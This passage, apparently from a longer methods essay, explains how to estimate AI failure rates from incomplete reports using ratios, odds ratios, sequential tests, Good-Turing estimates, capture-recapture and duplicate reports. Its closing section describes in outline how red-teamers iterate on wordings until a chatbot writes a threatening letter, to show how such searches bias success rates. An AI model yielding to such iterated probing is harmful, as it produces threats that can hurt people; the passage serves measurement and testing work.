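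The company must also know that the event happened. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer with poor monitoring will have less to report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so the most careful company could file the most reports.

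Finally, companies have to decide whether an event qualifies. Under SB 53, a model's deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Two honest companies could disagree about whether the same log meets that standard. Suppose AI systems cause 10,000 harms in a year, 50 of which are serious enough for a reporting law. If companies detect 40 of these and judge that 30 qualify, the regulator learns of 60% of the serious harms and none of the other 9,950.

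Data on security breaches show how a disclosure rule can shape a sample. In one year of Verizon's records, which Mengesha and colleagues examine, 28% of security incidents in the financial sector were confirmed breaches. Among large financial firms, the figure was about 87%. The researchers doubt that attacks on large firms succeed that often. They think these firms have to investigate and disclose breaches but deal privately with failed attacks, so the failures never reach Verizon.

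The public may not see the new reports. The EU law doesn't require authorities to combine or publish them, and the two state laws don't require public disclosure of incidents, so outside analysts could still be relying mainly on news coverage.

### Whether to count incidents anyway

Wei and Heim's review in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that most people who write about AI governance favour incident reporting. One well-documented case can prove that a harm is possible and reveal a cause that pre-release testing missed. Counting verified cases also gives a minimum number of harms. Officials told Mengesha and colleagues that even a minimum would help with risk assessments.

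NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation is a precedent for collecting reports without calculating rates from them. According to *The Agent Incident Registry*, NASA states that these reports can't be used to estimate the total frequency of events or a stable trend. Atherton and McGregor similarly recommend using the AI Incident Database as a map of documented events. They advise against using incident counts to compare safety without a defensible measure of exposure and an account of coverage bias.

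A count without a denominator can't be read as a rate, but Santoro goes too far in calling all such counts "uninterpretable". If a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide, its maker has a problem to fix whether the chatbot held a million conversations that year or a billion.

A more practical worry is that people will use the counts to set priorities, even when they know the counts' limits. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that its figures don't show how common each harm is, then bases its first three recommendations to policymakers on them. One is to require consent checks and other safeguards on tools that make images of real people, because sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents. That many cases of such a serious harm may well justify the rule, but they don't show that policymakers should address this harm before compulsive use, which the databases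 are much less likely to record.

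## Comparing groups and periods using reports

A company may want to know whether its chatbot fails more often in long conversations than in short ones, or less often than it did last year. It can sometimes learn this from reports even when it can't use them to estimate a failure rate, because the unknown probability that a failure is reported cancels out of a ratio between two groups or periods if it is the same for both.

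### Two groups in the same month

In the company's month, 200,000 long conversations produced 900 reported failures and 800,000 short ones produced 300. In each group, the number of reported failures per conversation equals the failure rate p times the share of failures that users report, a. Dividing the figure for long conversations (L) by the figure for short ones (S) gives

(p_L × a_L) / (p_S × a_S) = (p_L / p_S) × (a_L / a_S)

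The left side is 0.45% divided by 0.0375%, or 12. If users report the same share of failures in both groups, the last term is 1 and long conversations fail 12 times as often. This ratio doesn't depend on the share reported. If it is 40%, the failure rates are 1.1% and 0.09%, and if it is 4%, they are 11% and 0.9%.

Equal reporting is a much weaker assumption than a known reporting rate, but it can still be wrong. Someone who has spent an hour on a conversation may be more likely to complain when it fails. If users reported three times as large a share of failures in long conversations as in short ones, the true ratio would be 4. The breakdown point for the claim that long conversations are worse is 12, the ratio of reporting rates that would explain the whole difference.

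The calculation doesn't require the total number of conversations, so a consumer group that knew only that a fifth of them were long would get the same ratio. The method also works for an incident database if the analyst knows the relative exposure of the two groups. But the failures must be confirmed. The raw complaints would give a ratio of 6 instead of 12, because a larger share of the complaints about short conversations were unfounded.

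### A fourfold rise in complaints

The same cancellation applies when comparing two periods. Suppose the company's use triples over a year while its complaints quadruple, and reviewers confirm the same share of complaints as before. Suppose also that users have become twice as likely to report a failure.

| | First month | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | × 3 |
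| Reported failures | 1,200 | 4,800 | × 4 |
| Share of failures reported | 4% | 8% | × 2 |
| All failures | 30,000 | 60,000 | × 2 |
| Failure rate | 3% | 2% | × 2/3 |

The failure rate has fallen by a third, since 4 / (3 × 2) = 2/3. If the initial reporting share were 40% instead of 4%, the rates would be 0.3% and 0.2%, which is also a fall of a third.

An analyst who allowed for the growth in use but not for the change in reporting would conclude that failures had risen by a third, from 0.12% to 0.16% of conversations. The actual direction of the trend depends on whether people's readiness to report failures grew by more or less than a third, which few companies could judge from memory.

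### Odds ratios

Medical researchers have long compared groups using samples chosen by outcome. In a *case-control study*, they recruit people who have a disease and people who don't, and compare how many in each group were exposed to a suspected cause. Sick people are heavily over-represented, but this doesn't affect the odds ratio if exposure doesn't influence who gets recruited within each group.

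User reports can serve as a rough case-control study, with confirmed failures as the cases and cleared conversations as the controls. Each group's odds of failure among the reports are its true odds times its selection ratio, so dividing one group's odds by the other's removes the selection ratio if it is the same in both:

(900/300) / (300/500) = 3 / 0.6 = 5

By this method, the odds of failure are 5 times as high in long conversations as in short ones, while the earlier method gave a failure rate 12 times as high. The results differ because users sent unfounded complaints about 0.15% of long conversations but only about 0.06% of short ones. Using the odds ratio means assuming that this 2.4-fold difference arises because people in long conversations complain more readily about everything, including failures. The earlier method requires assuming that they report failures no more readily than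 anyone else. Neither assumption is obviously right, but under both, failures are estimated to be much more common in long conversations.

An odds ratio is close to a ratio of failure rates only when failures are rare. Cummings explains this for disease in *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios*. If 30% of short conversations failed, an odds ratio of 5 would mean that 68% of long ones failed, which is only 2.3 times the rate for short ones.

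### Groups that send more than their share of reports

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect, while reports are still arriving, that a system harms some groups more than others. The method is for a database where people report their own experience of one system, such as a lender's algorithm. The paper excludes catalogues of AI accidents, which cover many systems. The database's operator must know what share of the system's users belongs to each group, but doesn't need to know which reports are true.

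Let Y = 1 mean that a person suffered the harm and R = 1 that the person sent a report. A group G is over-represented by a factor β if its share of the reports is β times its share of all users. The other ingredient is the number of reports per harm:

ρ = P(R = 1) / P(Y = 1) for everyone, and ρ_G = P(R = 1 | G) / P(Y = 1 | G) for the group

Suppose the group's ratio is at most b times the average, so ρ_G ≤ bρ. The group's *relative risk* is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Replacing each rate of harm with the reporting rate divided by the reports per harm gives

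relative risk = P(Y = 1 | G) / P(Y = 1) = [P(R = 1 | G) / P(R = 1)] × (ρ / ρ_G)

By Bayes' rule, the term in square brackets equals P(G | R = 1) / P(G), the group's over-representation. This ratio is at least β, and ρ/ρ_G is at least 1/b, so the relative risk is at least β/b.

In the paper's example, a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, and no group's ratio of reports to harms is more than 1.25 times the average. The group therefore suffers harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. For the chatbot company, long conversations make up 20% of traffic and 60% of reports, so their share of reports is 3 times their share of traffic (β = 3). If their ratio of reports to failures is at most 1.5 times the average (b ≤ 1.5), long conversations fail at least twice as often as the average conversation.

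The limit b has to cover false reports as well as true ones, because a group whose members often make false reports can have a high ratio of reports to harms even if its harmed members are no more likely to report than harmed people in other groups.

Dai and colleagues also derive a minimum for the group's absolute rate of harm. Let t be the reporting rate of harmed members and f that of unharmed members, each divided by the average reporting rate of all users. If t is larger than f, then

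rate of harm in the group ≥ (β − f) / (t − f)

With β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half the group was harmed. But this formula needs the reporting rates, which nobody has. For the company's long conversations, t is about 200 in the low-failure world and 20 in the high-failure world, so the formula gives about 1.1% and 11% respectively, which is again a tenfold uncertainty.

### Testing after every report

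An operator who checks for over-representation after each new report has many chances to mistake chance variation for a real difference. An ordinary significance test is designed for a single check, and repeating it after every report would eventually produce a false alarm. A *sequential test* uses a stricter threshold to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level.

One of the two designs in the paper counts the reports from each group. It flags a group when its count exceeds the number expected under the chosen β by more than a safety margin, which grows more slowly than the number of reports. A quicker version uses a narrower margin that is only approximately valid, so the researchers don't let it flag any group during the first few dozen reports.

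The other design works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from a particular group, at odds that give no expected profit unless the group is over-represented by more than β. If it isn't, the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%, so a large fortune is evidence that it is. The threshold rises in proportion to the number of groups tested. To test 29 groups with a 10% overall chance of a false alarm, the gambler must reach $290 on one of them.

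Dai and colleagues ran these tests on reports to the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System that mentioned myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccine. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. All the tests flagged men aged 18–29 before any other group. The table shows how many reports each test needed.

| Over-representation tested (β) | Approximate counting test | Exact counting test | Betting test |
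|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 69 | 61 |
| 2.5 | 49 | 74 | 69 |
| 3 | 70 | 111 | 80 |

The earliest alarm would have come on February 22, 2021, and the latest on April 20. The tests flagged males aged 12–17 after 241 to 612 reports, mostly in May and June, because the vaccine was not authorised for ages 12–15 until May 10. Studies confirming that young men faced the greatest risk appeared later.

The researchers chose myocarditis with hindsight, although they suggest that case studies from early 2021 could have pointed an operator to it. Screening 1,000 symptoms at once would have raised the betting threshold from $290 to $290,000, but because winnings multiply, the gambler would need only a little over twice as much evidence to reach it. A bigger concern is that the false-alarm guarantee covers chance alone. If young men had simply been more willing to report, the tests would have flagged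 them just the same.

### What the mortgage experiment added

Nobody knows the true number of myocarditis cases behind those reports, so Dai and colleagues also tested their method on US mortgage data from 2019, where they could calculate the true rates of harm. They defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They took 183,000 refused applicants from three large lenders, formed 115 groups by race, sex and age, and simulated who would complain. The table shows the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports.

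| Who complains | Largest b | Reports needed at β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports needed at β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of applicants with healthy finances, 10% of those struggling | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| 10% of applicants with healthy finances, 90% of those struggling | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

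The groups that the betting test flagged first did suffer more harm, even when most complaints came from people whose finances gave the lender a reason to refuse them. The theory can't fully explain this success, because with b at 2.7 and β at 1.8 it guarantees only a relative risk of at least 0.67, which is compatible with less harm than average.

The approximate counting test was much faster but less reliable. In one setting, it raised an alarm after only 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05. That figure may be a misprint, since the neighboring settings had 1.47 and 1.58. Every test needed more reports at higher values of β, and in some settings the exact counting test raised no alarm within 40,000 reports.

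The simulation made an important assumption that favored the method, which was that an applicant's chance of complaining depended only on their finances. Two people in the same financial position were therefore equally likely to complain, whatever their race, sex or age. In reality, some groups may trust a complaints office less than others do, and the experiment doesn't show how the tests would perform in that case.

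### When groups report at different rates

Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, offer a method that allows each group its own reporting rate. It estimates *relative prevalence*, which is how many times more common a condition is in one group than in another. An example with two languages shows how it works:

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
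| Reported failures per long conversation | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Reported failures per short conversation | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Share of conversations that are long | 20% | 50% |
| Reported failures per conversation, overall | 0.112% | 0.055% |

If conversations of the same length fail equally often in both languages, the chatbot fails about twice as often in Spanish as in English, although the overall figures suggest that it fails half as often. On that assumption, English speakers must be four times as ready to report a failure, because they report four times as many in conversations of each length. Long conversations must fail ten times as often as short ones, because they produce ten times as many reported failures in both languages. If the failure rate is set at 1 for short conversations and 10 for long ones, the average is 2.8 in English and 5.5 in Spanish.

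The general method rests on three assumptions. Every reported case is real, every real case within a group has the same chance of being reported, and people with the same recorded features x have the same chance of the condition whichever group g they belong to. Under these assumptions,

P(report | x, g) = P(condition | x) × c_g

where c_g is the group's reporting rate. As in the company's two worlds, the data determine only the product. But any error in the scale of P(condition | x) cancels when the analyst averages it over each group and divides one average by the other.

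The third assumption is doubtful for a chatbot, which may well handle the same request worse in Spanish. Shanmugam and Pierson point out that the method would then understate the gap, so its estimate would still be a valid minimum. But if English conversations of each length failed three times as often as Spanish ones, English would have the higher overall failure rate, and the method would wrongly rank Spanish as higher. The researchers provide checks that can expose some violations, but none can prove the assumptions true.

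Doctors diagnose only about a quarter of true cases of intimate partner violence, and this share differs between racial groups. Using hospital records of women admitted through an emergency department, the method estimated that intimate partner violence was about twice as common among patients recorded as "legally unmarried" as among the others. This agrees with earlier research, but it can't be checked against the records because they don't show the true prevalence. In simulations based on real hospital records, where the true values were known, the method stayed accurate, while some existing methods gave prevalence ratios more than four times too high.

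They also applied it to 448,000 comments on news sites, assuming that annotators had missed some toxic ones. The estimated toxicity rate was highest among comments that mentioned transgender, Black, Muslim or homosexual people.

### Reporting ratios in drug safety

Drug regulators usually don't know how many people take a drug, so they compare reports with other reports. The standard measure is the *reporting odds ratio*. Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, illustrate it with Dutch reports about patients over 50:

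| | Signs of heart failure | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Patient took a diuretic | 78 | 1,697 |
| Patient took no diuretic | 227 | 7,820 |

The reporting odds ratio is (78/1,697) / (227/7,820) = 1.58. A similar measure, the *proportional reporting ratio*, divides the share of diuretic reports that mention heart failure by the share of other reports that do, which gives 1.56. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) favours the odds ratio, based on the principles of case-control studies.

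Several kinds of under-reporting cancel out of the ratio. If doctors report every reaction to diuretics twice as readily as reactions to other drugs, both numbers in the top row double and the ratio stays at 1.58. If they report heart failure three times as readily as other reactions, both numbers in the left column triple and the ratio stays the same. A reporting habit that affects one *combination* of drug and reaction does change the ratio. For example, Van der Heijden and colleagues note that doctors rarely report hair loss after chemotherapy, because they expect it, but do report it when a pill for nail fungus causes it. If doctors reported heart failure 58% more readily specifically in patients on diuretics, that alone would account for the ratio of 1.58. Diuretics are also a common treatment for heart failure, which could explain the ratio even if the drugs don't cause the condition.

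An analyst can sometimes cancel the combination effect too, by comparing two odds ratios. The ratio for diuretics and heart failure was 1.29 among patients who took no anti-inflammatory painkillers and 3.04 among those who took them, or about 2.35 times as high. A reporting habit specific to diuretics and heart failure would affect both ratios equally, so it can't explain the difference unless taking the painkillers changes the habit.

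Reporting odds ratios are useful for AI incident databases because they can be calculated without knowing how much a system is used or how often it works correctly, but they compare the mix of failures rather than the rate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 reported failures of chatbot A involve medical advice, compared with 100 of 1,000 for chatbot B. The reporting odds ratio for A relative to B is 3.9. But if B fails ten times as often as A overall, and users report the same share of every kind of failure, B gives bad medical advice more than three times as often as A. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, warn that researchers keep misusing these ratios to estimate how common side effects are or to rank drugs by safety. They recommend using the ratios only as a first screen before experts read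 the cases, typically requiring at least three reports and a confidence interval entirely above 1.

### Publicity and changing habits

Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods, "assuming a fixed measurement protocol". The trend example shows that the arithmetic is right. But people's reporting habits can change even when the protocol stays fixed, and then the biases may not cancel out.

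In March 2007, a Dutch consumer programme watched by about 2 million people raised doubts about statins, which lower cholesterol. A follow-up told viewers that they could report side effects to the national centre. *Media attention and the influence on the reporting odds ratio* (van Hunsel, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2010) compares the number of reports patients sent before and after the broadcast. Reports about statins rose from 30 in the four months before March to 251 in the next four, while reports about all other drugs rose only from 303 to 353. Patients could report to the centre in both periods. An analyst who assumed that patients were equally likely to report side effects in both periods would have concluded that statins had become about eight times as harmful.

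Using the other drugs as a control would hardly have helped, because a control series corrects for publicity only if it received the same publicity. Reports for the other drugs rose by only 17%, so adjusting for that rise reduces the apparent increase in harm only from 8.4-fold to 7.2-fold.

Reporting odds ratios were more stable. For combinations of statins and side effects, the ratios before and after the programme had a correlation of 0.83, and van Hunsel and colleagues conclude that media attention doesn't necessarily distort them. A correlation is weak evidence for this, since it would be just as high if every ratio had doubled. The mix of complaints also changed. Muscle and joint problems, which the programme had featured, appeared in 53% of statin reports before it and 74% afterwards, so their odds rose 2.5-fold. The changes for memory loss and depression were not statistically significant,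 but the numbers were too small to rule out large changes.

A larger shift followed television coverage in New Zealand of a switch to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) reports that monthly reports of side effects rose from 6 before any coverage to 79 while the television stories were running. Monthly reports of suicidal thoughts, which the stories mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24, and those of dizziness, which the stories didn't mention, rose from 0.2 to 7. MacKrill and colleagues attribute much of the increase to the *nocebo effect*, in which people who expect side effects notice or develop them. If so, the publicity changed how patients felt as well as how readily they reported it.

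The number of reports can also change without a scandal. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes the Weber effect, in which the number of reports about a drug rises soon after its launch and then declines. AI products launch far more often than drugs do, so someone comparing a new model's first month with an old model's last month could mistake this pattern for a change in quality.

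These increases are large compared with the margins in many comparisons. In the trend example, the direction would reverse if users became only a third more likely to report a failure. Comparing long and short conversations in the same month is safer, because a news story about the chatbot would probably affect reporting of both. Users would also have to be 12 times as likely to report a failure in a long conversation as in a short one to overturn the result.

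A company can also compare kinds of failure within one product, which removes the effect of publicity about the product as a whole. In the statin reports, this reduced a spurious eightfold increase to a 2.5-fold shift towards muscle and joint complaints. But it would also hide a real increase if every kind of failure became eight times as common, because the mix of reports and the reporting odds ratios would stay the same.

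## Estimating unreported failures from repeated reports

When a complaint reaches the chatbot company, its reviewers can check whether they have seen the same problem before. If nearly every complaint describes a familiar problem, users have probably already reported most of the problems they will report, but if half describe something new, many kinds of failure are probably still missing. Statisticians can use these repeats to estimate what a collection lacks, without knowing anyone's reporting rate. But the estimate depends on an assumption about how repeats arise, and that assumption is wrong for most collections of AI failures.

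### Failure types that appear once

Suppose the reviewers sort the company's 1,200 confirmed failures into types, such as invented citations and wrong drug doses, and 60 types appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* divides 60 by 1,200 to give a 5% chance that the next confirmed failure will be of a new type. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

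It isn't obvious why types seen once should reveal anything about types never seen. Suppose failures arrive as independent random draws, and let pⱼ be the chance that a draw is of type j. Type j is new on draw n + 1 if the first n draws all miss it and the next one hits it, which has probability pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ. Adding up all the types gives

chance that draw n + 1 is of a new type = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ

Now count the types that appear exactly once in all n + 1 draws. The single appearance of type j could fall on any of the n + 1 draws, and the other n must miss it, so

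expected number of types seen once = (n + 1) Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ

Dividing the expected number of types seen exactly once by the number of draws gives the chance of a new type. This identity holds no matter how many types there are or how rare they are. *Forking* (2026) applies it to the text that can follow a given passage. In practice the analyst has n draws rather than n + 1, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the excess is at most 1/n.

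Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose the estimate as a way to decide when software is ready for release. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs and compared the estimate with the true chance that a user's next bug would be one the testers had not seen:

| Bug encounters in testing | True chance of an unseen bug | Average estimate | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
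|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27.7% | 29.3% | 53% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 8.1% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.59% | 0.63% | 89% |

The estimate they call an upper bound is one only on average. With 25 encounters, it fell below the true chance in 47% of samples. A developer who wants a limit that holds 95% of the time has to add a margin. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes a standard formula that puts this margin at about 15 percentage points for 1,200 draws, so the company's 5% estimate would show only that the chance is below about 20%.

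Developers also tend to recalculate the estimate as testing goes on and stop when it looks low enough, so they are more likely to stop after a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. The method uses the same betting idea as one of the tests Dai and colleagues ran on vaccine reports. Li and colleagues tried it on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had grouped into 538 types. At first, the chance that the next session would contain an unseen type of failure was about 15%. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that this chance had fallen below 10%.

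These figures depend on how finely the reviewers divide failures into types. The estimate would be 100% if they treated each of the 1,200 failures as unique, and zero if they assigned them all to a single type called "bad answer". Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not have prevented it. They also warn that the method ignores severity, so an unseen failure could be catastrophic even if the chance of encountering one is small.

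### Why the draws must be random encounters

The company's 5% estimate applies to the next failure that a user *reports*. The low-failure and high-failure worlds produce identical reports, so the estimate is 5% in both, although the first has 1,800 unreported failures and the second has 28,800. The estimate also excludes failures that no user could notice, because they are never reported. The company would need a random sample of encounters to learn about the next failure that a user *encounters*. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend automatic records, such as crash logs, that count how many users each bug affects.

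They tested their method on simulated bugs because public bug archives don't contain those counts. People usually file a bug once, however many users run into it. If an archive's 500 entries each describe a different bug, the estimate is 100%, even if no other bugs exist. Editors of incident databases remove repeats on purpose. In *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*, Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson (2022) describe a tool they built partly to stop the AI Incident Database from accepting the same incident more than once. The database does keep several articles about one incident, but their number depends on how much the story interested the press.

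Deliberate searches cause a different problem, because testers change what they try in response to what they find. A tester who moves on after each success will see every type of failure only once, so the estimated share of failures that belong to unreported types will be 100%. A tester who keeps repeating a trick that works will see few types only once, so the estimate will be close to zero even if the tester has barely explored the system. Neither estimate is a good guide to what ordinary users will encounter.

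Some adaptive searches distort the estimate less. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares software testing to an ecologist's survey of a rainforest, with program behaviours as the species. Böhme studied a *fuzzer*, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and concentrates on those that have revealed new behaviour. In tests on six programs that took 8.2 months of computing time in total, the estimates had fairly little bias and improved as the fuzzer ran. But Böhme was estimating the chance that the *fuzzer's* next input would reveal something new. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that this chance reflects how the fuzzer generates inputs, and a bug that it triggers constantly may affect no real users.

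Testers can also concentrate on risky tasks if they choose each task at random and record its probability of being chosen. Li and colleagues then reweight the results to match expected use.

Fixing a bug can also undermine the estimate, because users can then reach bugs that the first one hid. As Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue, the estimate automatically covers these hidden bugs in the software as tested, since only users who get past the first bug can reach the next. But suppose a crash stops 10% of testers at the same menu, and every known bug has appeared at least twice, so the estimate is zero. Once the developer fixes the crash, that 10% can reach whatever is behind the menu, and the old reports contain no information about it.

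Many types of failure can remain undiscovered even when the chance of encountering a new type is low. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) uses results from the theory of computation to argue that the number of undiscovered security flaws is practically unlimited. If so, testers have no total to estimate, although their chance of encountering one of those flaws could still be tiny. Individual events are easier to count than types because only a limited number can happen in a given month.

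### Overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An analyst can use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, on two lists of failures. Suppose list A has 200 failures, list B has 150, and 30 are on both. List A therefore caught 30 of the 150 failures on list B, or 20%. If it also caught 20% of all failures, then its 200 entries are a fifth of the total:

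total = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists contain 320 different failures between them, so they missed 680.

This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a failure on list B is no more likely than any other to be on list A. If there were really 2,000 failures, independent lists of 200 and 150 would share about 200 × 150 / 2,000 = 15 entries. If something made the same failures likely to reach both lists and doubled the overlap to 30, the analyst would see the same data and still conclude that there were 1,000 failures. The lists would have missed 1,680 failures, but the analyst would estimate that they had missed 680.

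An odds ratio can express this dependence. In the example with 2,000 failures, the odds of being on list B are 30 to 170 for failures on list A and 120 to 1,680 for the rest, which gives a ratio of about 2.5. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that the true number of missed cases equals the number under independence multiplied by this ratio. An analyst can therefore do a sensitivity analysis:

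| Odds ratio between the lists | Failures on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 340 | 660 |
| 1 (independent) | 680 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 1,700 | 2,020 |
| 5 | 3,400 | 3,720 |
| 10 | 6,800 | 7,120 |

The ratio can be below 1 if, for example, the editors of one list skip failures that the other already covers. For AI incidents, it is more likely to be well above 1, because the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both draw mainly on news reports.

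Suppose 2,000 incidents happen, journalists cover 1,000 of them, and two databases share news coverage as their source, independently picking 200 and 150 of the covered incidents at random. The databases will have about 30 entries in common, so the formula will give an estimate of about 1,000, which is the number of incidents in the news. The estimate would be the same if 50,000 incidents had happened and journalists had still covered 1,000.

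Even as an estimate of news coverage, 1,000 would probably be too low in practice, because both databases are more likely to include a famous incident than an obscure one. Mistakes in matching entries can raise the estimate. If the analyst recognised only 15 of the 30 shared entries, it would double to 2,000. That would be the right answer in the first example, but only because two errors cancelled out.

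Adding a third news-based database would not solve the problem, because an incident that no journalist covered would be absent from all three lists. A failure can be on or off each list, which makes eight combinations, and the analyst can count the failures in all of them except "on none". Those seven counts are enough to estimate how strongly each pair of lists depends on each other, but only if the dependence between two lists is the same for failures on the third list as for failures off it. The analyst can't test that assumption without the missing eighth count.

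Theodoro shows that an estimate from three lists can be badly wrong without any sign of trouble. He took complete records of AI agents' actions, deleted entries from three logs at random, and used the overlaps between the logs to estimate the total number of actions. When every entry was equally likely to be deleted, the 95% intervals contained the true number in 95% of trials. But one log could not show certain kinds of action at all. When the loss rate for those actions was a tenth higher than for others, the intervals contained the true number in only 65% of trials. When it was a fifth higher, they did so in only 19%, or 25% in a repeat with different random deletions.

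The intervals were barely wider than before, and nothing else in the output indicated a problem. A 95% interval accounts for chance variation under the model's assumptions, so it can be narrow and wrong when those assumptions fail. At much higher loss rates, the intervals again contained the true value about 90% of the time, but only because they had widened from 39 actions to about 1,900.

An analyst can guarantee that two lists are independent by drawing one at random from all uses. Otherwise, it helps to choose lists from different sources, such as news stories and insurance claims. Some dependence would probably remain, because a serious injury is more likely than a minor one to reach both a newspaper and an insurer.

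### Several reports of the same event

When several people can see the same problem, the number who report it helps show how readily people report. City governments have good data of this kind because residents often report the same pothole or fallen tree. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) use these duplicates to estimate how long problems go unreported.

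The city doesn't know when a tree fell, but the first report shows that it has fallen. The researchers start counting at that moment and stop when an inspector arrives, or after a fixed period if that comes sooner. They assume that reports arrive independently at a constant average rate, which makes the number of reports follow a *Poisson distribution*. The estimated rate is then

reports per day = further reports / days between the first report and the end of the count

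Suppose a city has records of 100 fallen trees, which it inspected an average of five days after the first report. Over those 500 tree-days (100 trees times five days), residents sent 50 further reports. The rate is 0.1 reports per tree per day, so a fallen tree waits an average of 10 days for its first report. The first reports don't count towards the rate, because every tree in the records has one by definition. Including them would give 150 / 500 = 0.3 a day, which is three times too high.

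We can also use the rate to roughly estimate how many trees nobody reported. If a tree would lie for 20 days before someone cleared it without a report, the Poisson probability that nobody reports it in that time is e^(−0.1 × 20), or about 14%. The 100 reported trees would then be about 86% of the total, leaving about 16 unreported.

Liu and colleagues applied their method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees and more than 900,000 reports to two Chicago departments. In New York, they estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition took 2.2 days to be reported in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. They estimated that problems with roots, sewers and pavements took 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as fast as others, so a map of raw complaints would have been a poor guide to where the problems were.

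They checked these estimates against Tropical Storm Isaias, which damaged many trees in New York on a known date, August 4, 2020. After they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method therefore seems much better at comparing groups than at predicting when someone will report a particular tree. The check covered only damage reported within ten days, so it can't show whether the method works for damage that nobody reported.

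The researchers also can't use duplicates to estimate how often people fail to report incidents that could produce only one report, because if that report is never made, the city has no record of the incident. In the model they mainly used, 66% of incidents belonged to this group, perhaps because the request was personal or because an official had marked the tree as already reported.

The reports must also be independent. If people don't report a tree because they see that someone else already has, the estimated rate will be too low and the estimated number of unreported trees too high. If one person's report prompts the neighbours to send their own, the errors are reversed. News articles are therefore unsuitable as duplicate reports of AI incidents, because many of the articles that the OECD monitor groups under one event may follow the same original story.

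Liu and colleagues suggest applying their method to software bugs, and it could work for AI failures that many people can see, such as an offensive post by a public chatbot account. It can't work for failures in separate private conversations, because only one user could report each failure, and that user's second complaint would not be independent of the first.

A company could instead treat a bug that affects many conversations as one event and count the reports about it. This would help predict how long a similar bug might go unnoticed, but not how many conversations it would affect, because that estimate still requires the share of failures that users report, which is unknown.

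## Red-team findings

Red-teamers try to cause failures, so they can find problems that no user would notice or report. But how often they succeed depends on how they search as well as on how the system behaves.

### How a search selects its findings

Suppose a tester wants a chatbot to write a threatening letter. The chatbot flatly refuses 29 of the first 30 wordings and gives a hesitant reply to the other. The tester works on variations of that wording, succeeds on the 41st attempt, writes up the success and moves on to another task. The earlier answers guided each new attempt, so the attempts cluster where the chatbot is weakest. Testers select on the outcome deliberately, because trying requests at random would waste most of the budget.

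Stopping at the first success distorts the rate even if the tester records every attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. A tester who succeeds on the 10th attempt would report a rate of 10%, and one who succeeds on the 200th would report 0.5%. Across many such testers, the reported rates would average 4.7%, almost five times the true chance. Dividing all the testers' successes by all their attempts would give about 1%, but only if the total includes the attempts of testers who gave up. If some attempts are more likely to succeed than others, this pooled rate is an average over the attempts the testers chose to make.

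A larger budget also produces more findings. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has a 10% chance of turning up in 100 attempts and a 63% chance of turning up in 1,000. A company that expands its red team will probably find more failures even if its product hasn't changed.

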